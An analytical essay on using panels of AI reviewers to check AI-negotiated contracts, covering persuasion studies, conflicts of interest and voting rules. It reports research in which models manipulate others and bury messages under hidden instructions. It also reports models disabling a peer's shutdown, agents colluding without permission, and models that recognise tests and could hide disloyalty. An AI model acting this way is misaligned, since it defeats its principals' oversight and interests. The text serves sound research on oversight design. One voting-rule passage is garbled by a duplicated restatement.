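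In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which AI assistants shopped for customers and other AI agents represented restaurants or contractors. Some businesses used false credentials, invented popularity or frightening claims about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted these tactics well. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the manipulative businesses more often.

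A mixed panel could therefore include a reviewer that resists when the others give in. But the three models that resisted did so together, and two of the three that gave in were small. A principal should choose reviewers that have done well in persuasion tests, since a model from a different provider could be just as easy to sway.

When business agents sent their offers one after another, every assistant model favored the first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted persuasion, took the first offer every time in some conditions. The bias was smallest for GPT-4.1, which chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% when hiring contractors. A seller could exploit this bias by answering quickly, without making any argument.

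The frontier models showed almost no such preference when three identical businesses appeared together in a list of search results. It may therefore help to show a reviewer competing versions side by side, such as B's definition of "developable" next to one A wrote before the talks began. Shopping is only loosely comparable to contract review, though, because a shopper can reasonably stop at an acceptable offer, while a reviewer must keep looking for problems.

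Too much material also led to worse choices. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant conversations crowded the assistants' working text and made an early, poor offer more likely. These models are now old, but B could try to overload newer ones by adding hundreds of harmless pages to the draft.

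A reviewer's existing beliefs may matter more than B's skill in arguing. In one experiment in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), six models took turns arguing for false claims before three jurors, while Claude Opus 4.7 argued for the truth. The researchers varied the debater's instructions, its incentive to win and how far the jurors already leaned towards the false claim. The jurors' starting views had four times the effect of the next strongest factor on how far their beliefs shifted. If A's reviewers all learned from similar contracts that technical committees are usually harmless, B's defence of the annex could work on all of them.

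A can't judge the danger by which model B uses, either. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in five tasks, including bargaining, sales and debate. The average rank correlation between tasks was only 0.055, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The model that manipulated most often in debates did so least often in sales. A should record each reviewer's objections before B can answer them. B's answer may be right, but A can then see the reviewer's assessment from before B responded.

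### When the seller pays for the rating

A reviewer may serve the wrong side even when nobody has deceived it, as is well documented in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies judged how likely mortgage-based securities were to default. The bank selling the securities, not the investors who relied on the ratings, usually chose the agencies and paid their fees.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the three main credit rating agencies, gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Eventually, 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year lost it.

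The agencies made mistakes partly because sellers paid them, but also because the agencies shared assumptions. The main one was that house prices would not fall sharply nationwide and cause loans in many regions to default together. Even an honest agency with that assumption would have made many of the same mistakes.

Banks could also look for the agency most likely to give them a good rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, studied securities built from other asset-backed securities. Those rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. The researchers treat this as suggestive evidence of "ratings shopping", but riskier products may have ended up with a single rating for other reasons.

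Letting the party under review choose its reviewer can cancel the benefit of having several. Suppose three rating agencies each approve a bad security 20% of the time, independently of one another. If investors insist on approval from all three, a bad security passes 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If the bank can ask all three and needs only one approval, a bad security passes 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time, even though the agencies are just as honest and competent.

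Mergers are a closer parallel to contract review. When one company buys another, either board may ask an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter in which the bank judges whether the price is fair from a financial point of view. The board chooses and pays the bank. Often the bank also advises on the merger and earns part of its fee only if the deal goes through.

Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?*, found that 80% of the companies being bought and 37% of the buyers obtained fairness opinions. Buyers with an opinion paid lower premiums, especially when more than one adviser provided one. This is encouraging for separate review, since even reviewers with a conflict of interest were associated with better terms. But buyers with an opinion also had a 2.3% lower stock market return around the announcement, which suggests that investors distrusted these deals.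 The difference in returns was smaller when several advisers or a leading bank gave the opinion.

Buyers decide whether to get an opinion, and a board may be most likely to want one when it expects shareholders to object, so the study can't show exactly how much difference the opinions themselves made. Kisgen and colleagues conclude that the opinions both improve deals and give boards legal protection. A company that sells AI delegates might want reviews for legal protection, and a reviewer that approves everything would serve that purpose.

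### Who chooses, pays and instructs the reviewer

The company that sells an AI reviewer has revenue to protect, even though the reviewer itself has no use for a fee. Suppose a negotiation platform supplies A with both a delegate and a reviewer and earns a commission on every signed deal. Each valid objection then puts a commission at risk. The platform could pick a lenient model, or tell a strict one to mention only "serious" problems. It could do either without telling the model to lie, and A would probably never know.

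*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, proposes a legal duty of loyalty to deal with conflicts like this. Companies that develop and deploy AI agents would have to act in their users' best interests, much as a lawyer must for a client. The duty would fall on the companies because the law treats software as an instrument, and an AI agent has no assets to pay damages. The brief argues that disclosing a conflict is not enough, since a user may never see the options an agent rejected or how it made its choice.

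The brief is mainly about agents that shop or manage personal affairs, but its four obligations also make sense for contract review. A reviewer's provider would have to disclose business relationships that could influence the review, such as selling B its delegate. It could not steer A towards its own products or partners to A's disadvantage. It could use A's drafts and negotiating limits only for the review unless A agreed to other uses, which matters a great deal if B is also a customer. In sensitive areas such as finance, it would also need A's express consent before taking a high-stakes action such as signing.

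The proposed duty would apply only where an agent acts for the user with delegated authority, and only within the scope of that authority. It would probably cover a reviewer that can block a deal, but might not cover one that only gives advice. The duty would also require new legislation in the United States. Even then, Genasci Smith and colleagues expect that private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce it, because users can't see most breaches and typically lose only small amounts.

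Principal A can get some of the same protection without a new law by choosing the reviewers itself, paying them the same whether or not it signs, and requiring that they do no work for B on the deal. A should be careful with rewards for finding problems, because a provider that earns a bonus for each objection has a reason to make its reviewer raise false alarms.

A should also write the reviewer's instructions, because some models will follow a company's hidden instruction against the user's interests. In another experiment by Zaman and colleagues, six models each sorted a product manager's inbox of 20 emails. Under a hidden instruction, messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against the model's performance. When the instructions permitted manipulation, four of the six models buried important messages on that topic more often than other important messages, by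 more than 25 percentage points. Claude showed no such gap in nearly every condition.

A reviewer has the same power as that email assistant, since A may never read the clauses the reviewer doesn't mention. A can reduce the risk by running a model directly under its own instructions. If A buys a finished review service instead, it should at least insist on seeing the instructions the service gives the model. Neither step reveals a bias that the developer trained into the model.

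### AI systems that favour other AI systems

In all these cases a company's interests create the conflict. In theory, AI systems might also collude, siding with one another for reasons of their own. Experiments have found some favouritism between AI systems, beyond the tendency of AI judges to overrate models like themselves.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a human and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. A reviewer might similarly be too generous to a draft by B's delegate. But the models may have been responding only to the writing style, and the experiment gave them no reason to hide a flaw.

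*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tests for something closer to loyalty. The researchers put models in simulated work settings where another model faced shutdown, and told them about their past dealings with it. Nobody asked them to protect the other model, but some introduced errors into their work or disabled the shutdown process. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown about 15% of the time when the other model had been uncooperative, and almost always when it had been cooperative. This supports Drexler's advice against repeated dealings between systems that are supposed to check each other. A reviewer of A's deal should therefore have no history with either side's delegate.

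AI agents have also worked together without permission during ordinary testing. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report in which the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions, including malicious collaboration between agents, in 19 of 122 test cases.

None of this is collusion over a deal. To collude, A's reviewer would have to notice the trap in the annex, realise that silence would help B, and keep quiet even though its own principal would lose. Protecting a model from shutdown also differs from helping that model's owner get more star systems. The shutdown experiments made the other model's fate central to the scenario, while a contract review would give the reviewer little reason to think about it.

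A researcher could test for collusion more directly by starting with traps that a reviewer reliably reports, then telling the reviewer that B's delegate is a copy of it, or helped it in an earlier task, and having it read the same drafts again. If it reported 90% of the traps before and 70% afterwards, lack of ability would not explain the drop. The researcher would still need to include sound drafts, in case the extra information distracts the reviewer or makes it more cautious about objecting.

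### Reviewers that suspect a test

Planted traps are informative only if the reviewer treats them like real ones, and some recent models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that article, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

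Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of hidden concessions when it suspects a test and 60% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of planted cases, its measured catch rate is

0.96 × 90% + 0.04 × 60% = 89%.

The reviewer would catch 63% of concessions in real negotiations if it suspected a test in only 10% of them. A principal that trusted the test would expect the reviewer to miss about one concession in nine, when it would miss more than one in three.

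The problem is worse for tests of loyalty. A reviewer that can't understand the annex will miss the planted concession even if it suspects a test. But a disloyal reviewer that understands the annex can report every concession it believes was planted and stay silent about the real ones. A good record on planted concessions is therefore better evidence of ability than of loyalty.

Forecasts for contract review should not use the 96% figure directly. It comes from alignment tests of one model, whose scenarios may look more artificial than an ordinary commercial draft. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior.

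A could make its own tests harder to recognise by planting concessions in copies of real drafts, written in the style of the surrounding text. It would have to keep those copies separate from the version for signing. A could also have lawyers read a random sample of real drafts that the reviewers had passed. Suppose a fifth of all drafts contain a hidden concession and the reviewers never raise false alarms. If they catch 89% of the concessions, about 3 in every 100 drafts they pass will contain one, and if they catch only 63%, 8 or 9 will.

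A company that signs hundreds of contracts a year could detect that difference if its lawyers can find what the reviewers missed. Two communities negotiating a single permanent deal have no past drafts of their own to check, so they would have to rely on the reviewers' record in other negotiations.

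## How should the verdicts be combined?

Suppose three reviewers read a draft deal, and two approve it while one objects. Whether the principal signs depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. A single objection can block the deal, the majority can decide, or an examiner (a human or another AI system) can decide whether each objection holds. The choice of rule determines whether the same reviewers protect the principal well or badly.

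### A thousand deals

Suppose a principal considers 1,000 deals, and 50 of them are bad enough that it shouldn't sign them as they stand. Each of its three reviewers catches 60% of the bad deals and objects to 10% of the good ones. One reviewer alone would catch 30 bad deals and stop 95 good ones.

If the reviewers err independently and one objection blocks, a bad deal gets through only when all three miss it. The principal then catches

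50 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 47 bad deals and stops 950 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 257 good ones.

Under a majority rule, at least two must object, so the principal catches

Suppose three AI reviewers check 1,000 deals, of which 50 are bad. Each reviewer independently flags 60% of the bad deals and 10% of the good ones. A rule that stops any deal flagged by at least two reviewers would stop about 32 bad deals, or 50 × (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), and about 27 good ones, or 950 × (0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9).

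The vote removes most false alarms but catches only two more bad deals than a single reviewer would. An examiner that upholds 90% of valid objections and 10% of mistaken ones would do better. It would have to check 304 deals, but the principal would catch 42 bad ones and lose only 26 good ones.

If all three reviewers miss the same 20 bad deals, they catch 30 under any voting rule. In the middle column of the table, the reviewers succeed or fail together on half of the bad deals and err independently on the rest. False alarms are independent in every case.

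| Rule | Bad deals caught, independent misses | Half shared | Same blind spots | Good deals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks | 47 | 38 | 30 | 257 |
| Majority decides | 32 | 31 | 30 | 27 |
| Examiner checks each objection | 42 | 35 | 27 | 26 |

When the reviewers have identical blind spots, a lone objection is always a false alarm, and the majority rule is the best of the three. A lone objection is therefore worth heeding only if the reviewers notice different things. If their false alarms coincide too, the panel performs no better than one reviewer and costs three times as much. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that every voting threshold converges to the performance of a single reviewer as the correlation between the reviewers' errors approaches 1.

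Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence that a deal is good when the reviewers share blind spots. In the example, 5% of deals are bad before review. Among those that all three reviewers pass, the share of bad deals falls to 0.5% if the reviewers' misses are independent, but only to 2.8% if they have the same blind spots.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. A group votes on two options, one of which is correct. If all voters have the same probability of being right, above one half, and their votes are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and converges to 1. Under these conditions, reviewers that each catch 60% of bad deals would catch 65%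 as a majority of three, 75% as a majority of 11 and about 98% as a majority of 101.

Reviewers with shared blind spots violate the independence condition even if they never interact. According to the encyclopedia, considering one kind of case at a time can remove this dependence, but then the theorem applies only if voters are right more than half the time on every kind of case. Some cases are so misleading that most voters get them wrong, and on those a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

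For example, reviewers might catch 80% of ordinary traps, which make up two-thirds of the total, but only 20% of hard ones, for an average of 60%. As the panel grows, its majority will catch nearly all the ordinary traps and almost none of the hard ones, so its catch rate cannot rise above about 67%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the error rate of a majority vote by a very large panel approaches the share of cases on which the typical voter does worse than chance.

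With 11 reviewers, a majority would catch a hard trap about 1% of the time, but at least one reviewer would object 91% of the time. A counterparty that chooses its clauses carefully will use hard traps, so majority voting is a poor defence against deliberate ones.

### Fifteen models and a law exam

A majority vote can discard right answers that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

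The models averaged about 75%. Fifteen independent voters of that quality would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared mistakes made the vote much less accurate. The vote also counted the weaker models, two of which scored below 60%, as much as the strong ones. Still, it beat the average model by ten points, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which model is best and can't check the answers.

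Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answers. But 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A safer comparison uses the questions that at least four models got right. There were 278 of these (91%), 21 more than the vote got right.

To recover those answers, somebody has to tell a correct minority from a mistaken one, which is hard when each vote is only a letter on a multiple-choice exam. An objection to a contract is easier to test because it points to particular words. A pass doesn't show whether the reviewer read the annex to community A's deal or missed it, so two passes should not override one objection that A can check.

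Counting votes can also combine unrelated objections. If one reviewer objects to the annex and another to the choice of arbitrator, a majority has rejected the deal, but neither reviewer has confirmed the other's objection.

Weighting the votes is another option. In *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five small models judged whether a stored answer matched a customer's question. A majority vote was right 60% of the time, compared with 71% for a system that learned which judges to rely on for which questions. But with about 5,800 labelled examples the learned system did worse than the vote, and it needed tens of thousands to do clearly better. Few principals have that many old contracts with known traps to train on.

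### Reviewers that approve too much or too little

The right number of objections to require also depends on whether the reviewers tend to approve or to object. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check AI-written feedback on students' programs. Most recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Requiring only four objections raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, it also accepted more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

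Reviewers of computer hardware designs have the opposite tendency. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 faulty designs and 114 correct ones. In total, the models missed faults 59 times and rejected correct designs 325 times. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. If one objection could block a design, a panel with one of the worst reviewers would reject most correct designs. Reviewers had similar false-alarm problems in tests on contracts, so a principal should measure both error rates on its own kind of contract before choosing a rule.

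### Sending objections to an examiner

Breast cancer screening programmes have decades of experience with examining objections. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues analysed the screenings of 487,118 women in Norway in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022). Two radiologists there read every mammogram separately. If either marks it as suspicious, they discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A third radiologist joins if they can't agree.

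Only one of the two radiologists had flagged 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers that the screening detected. A rule that required both to flag a case would have missed all of these. If every woman whom either radiologist flagged had been recalled, there would have been about 50,000 recalls, but the discussions reduced this to 19,780.

Some real cancers, or at least early signs of them, were also dismissed in the discussions. Among the 30,242 dismissed cases, 117 women developed cancer before their next screening. The odds of this were 2.4 times as high for women whose cases were dismissed as for women neither radiologist had flagged. A dismissed objection can therefore still be informative. If A's examiner decides that the annex is probably harmless, A could still monitor what the committee excludes.

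*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* suggests how accurate an examiner might be. Two readers and an arbitrator together found 74.0% of cancers, compared with 63.5% for the first reader alone, and raised no more false alarms. Of the flagged cases it saw, the arbitrator upheld 91.2% of the cancers but cleared only 52.5% of the healthy cases. With an examiner that accurate, the principal in the example would catch 43 bad deals and stop 122 good ones. That is far fewer good deals than the 257 it loses when one objection is enough to block a deal, but more than four times as many as it loses under a majority vote.

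Radiologists have also examined objections from AI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software warned radiologists about suspicious mammograms that they had judged normal. They saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Negotiation differs from screening because a counterparty may try to mislead the examiner. For example, B could fill a draft with odd but harmless clauses so that A's examiner wastes time on false alarms.

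The examiner should test each objection without knowing how many reviewers support it. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) describes a case where ten AI reviewers unanimously confirmed a software flaw, but a single test showed that it did not exist. In another case, agents unanimously dismissed a flaw as impractical to trigger, until an agent with a different task found an easy way to trigger it. These are only two cases from one person's project, but they show that unanimous reviewers can be wrong both when they confirm a flaw and when they dismiss one.

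A panel can disagree even when it is working well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent 61% of the time. A principal with a large panel should expect to examine objections to most drafts.

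### What an objection must contain

An examiner can't do much with the statement that a draft "may be unfair to A". A useful objection names the clause, describes the harm, gives a scenario in which the harm occurs and proposes a correction. For A's deal, it could read as follows:

- **Clause:** the main division, the annex on "developable" resources and the clause that gives B everything else.
- **Harm:** A can receive much less than half of the total.
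- **Scenario:** B's committee excludes 30% of the resources, which the annex allows. A gets 35% and B gets 65%.
- **Correction:** divide the excluded resources equally as well.

The examiner can test each part of the objection separately. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words are in the draft. The examiner then checks whether the text permits each step of the scenario, recalculates the shares, and repeats the calculation with the correction made. If A now gets half regardless of what the committee does, the objection has identified the real cause. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a similar procedure for numerical criticisms of scientific papers. A model turns each criticism into a specific calculation, a separate check confirms that the numbers appear in the paper, and a program runs it.

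The correction also tests whether B is acting in good faith. If B never meant to exclude anything valuable, it loses almost nothing by splitting the leftovers equally. A refusal doesn't prove bad faith, but it gives A a reason to look more closely.

Explanations matter even when a verdict is correct. Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. A principal that acted on a wrong explanation might repair the wrong clause and sign a deal that is still faulty. Asking for the reason before the verdict also raised accuracy by 8 points on average for three weaker models, because a model that had already given a verdict rarely changed it.

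Requiring details makes false alarms easier to dismiss, but it will not eliminate them. Song told reviewers to give a location and grounds for every error, and the outside models still reported nearly 2,000 errors that weren't there.

It could also exclude some valid objections. If a protection is missing, the reviewer should say where it belongs and supply the wording. If a reviewer suspects a trap but can't locate it, the examiner could ask for a simpler draft or a guaranteed minimum share.

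### When blocking is worth the cost

Let *b* be the share of deals that are bad, *H* the harm from signing a bad deal instead of walking away, and *V* the value lost by walking away from a good one. Suppose a stricter rule catches an extra share *c* of the bad deals and stops an extra share *f* of the good ones. It is worth adopting if *b* × *c* × *H* is greater than (1 − *b*) × *f* × *V*, or

*H*/*V* > (1 − *b*)/*b* × *f*/*c*.

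In the example with independent errors, replacing a majority vote with a rule that one objection blocks the deal gives *c* = 0.936 − 0.648 = 0.288 and *f* = 0.271 − 0.028 = 0.243. The break-even ratio is 19 × 0.243/0.288, or about 16. A principal should let one objection block a deal only if signing a bad deal costs more than 16 times as much as losing a good one. If the reviewers share half of their blind spots, the ratio doubles to 32. If their errors are independent but a fifth of deals are bad instead of a twentieth, the ratio is 3.4.

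Cancer screening has a much lower ratio. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, recalling women whom only the second radiologist had flagged found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms. Recalling them is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 6.5 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

Li and Hai tested how much it helps to choose a rule this way. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code, then varied how serious the two kinds of error were relative to each other. Choosing the number of required approvals by relative severity, and allowing for errors the models shared, reduced losses by 16% compared with always using a majority. Considering severity while treating the models' errors as independent produced more than four-fifths of that improvement. A principal that knows little about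 its reviewers' shared blind spots can therefore still gain a lot by deciding which kind of error would be worse.

If the principal can undo a deal, *H* is at most what the principal loses by undoing it, and a lenient rule may be enough. An irreversible deal can have a much larger *H*, but walking away may be permanent too. Suppose again that A values having no deal as much as a 30% share. An honest deal gives A 50%, so *V* is 20 points. If B's committee excludes 60% of the resources, A gets 20%, and *H* is 10 points. Even if the committee excludes everything, *H* is 30 points, or 1.5 times *V*. With these numbers, A should not let a single unexamined objection end the talks.

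Examination suits A better because a valid objection can lead to a repair instead of a lost deal. It is worth the delay if the chance that the objection is right, multiplied by what the repair would save, exceeds what A would lose by waiting. In the thousand-deal example, about 15% of the deals that draw an objection are bad. If a repair would save A 15 points, A should accept losing up to about 2.3 points to the delay. If the committee could exclude everything, a repair would save 50 points, and A should accept losing up to 7.7.

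Sometimes the deadline arrives before the examiner has reached a conclusion and B refuses any correction. If *r* is the chance that the objection is right, A should walk away when *rH* is greater than (1 − *r*)*V*, which means

*r* > *V*/(*V* + *H*).

With *V* at 20 points, A should refuse to sign if it is more than 67% confident that the committee will exclude 60% of the resources, or more than 40% confident that the committee will exclude all of them. A community that couldn't survive without its share might put *H* at a hundred times *V*, and should then refuse even if the objection has only a 1% chance of being right.
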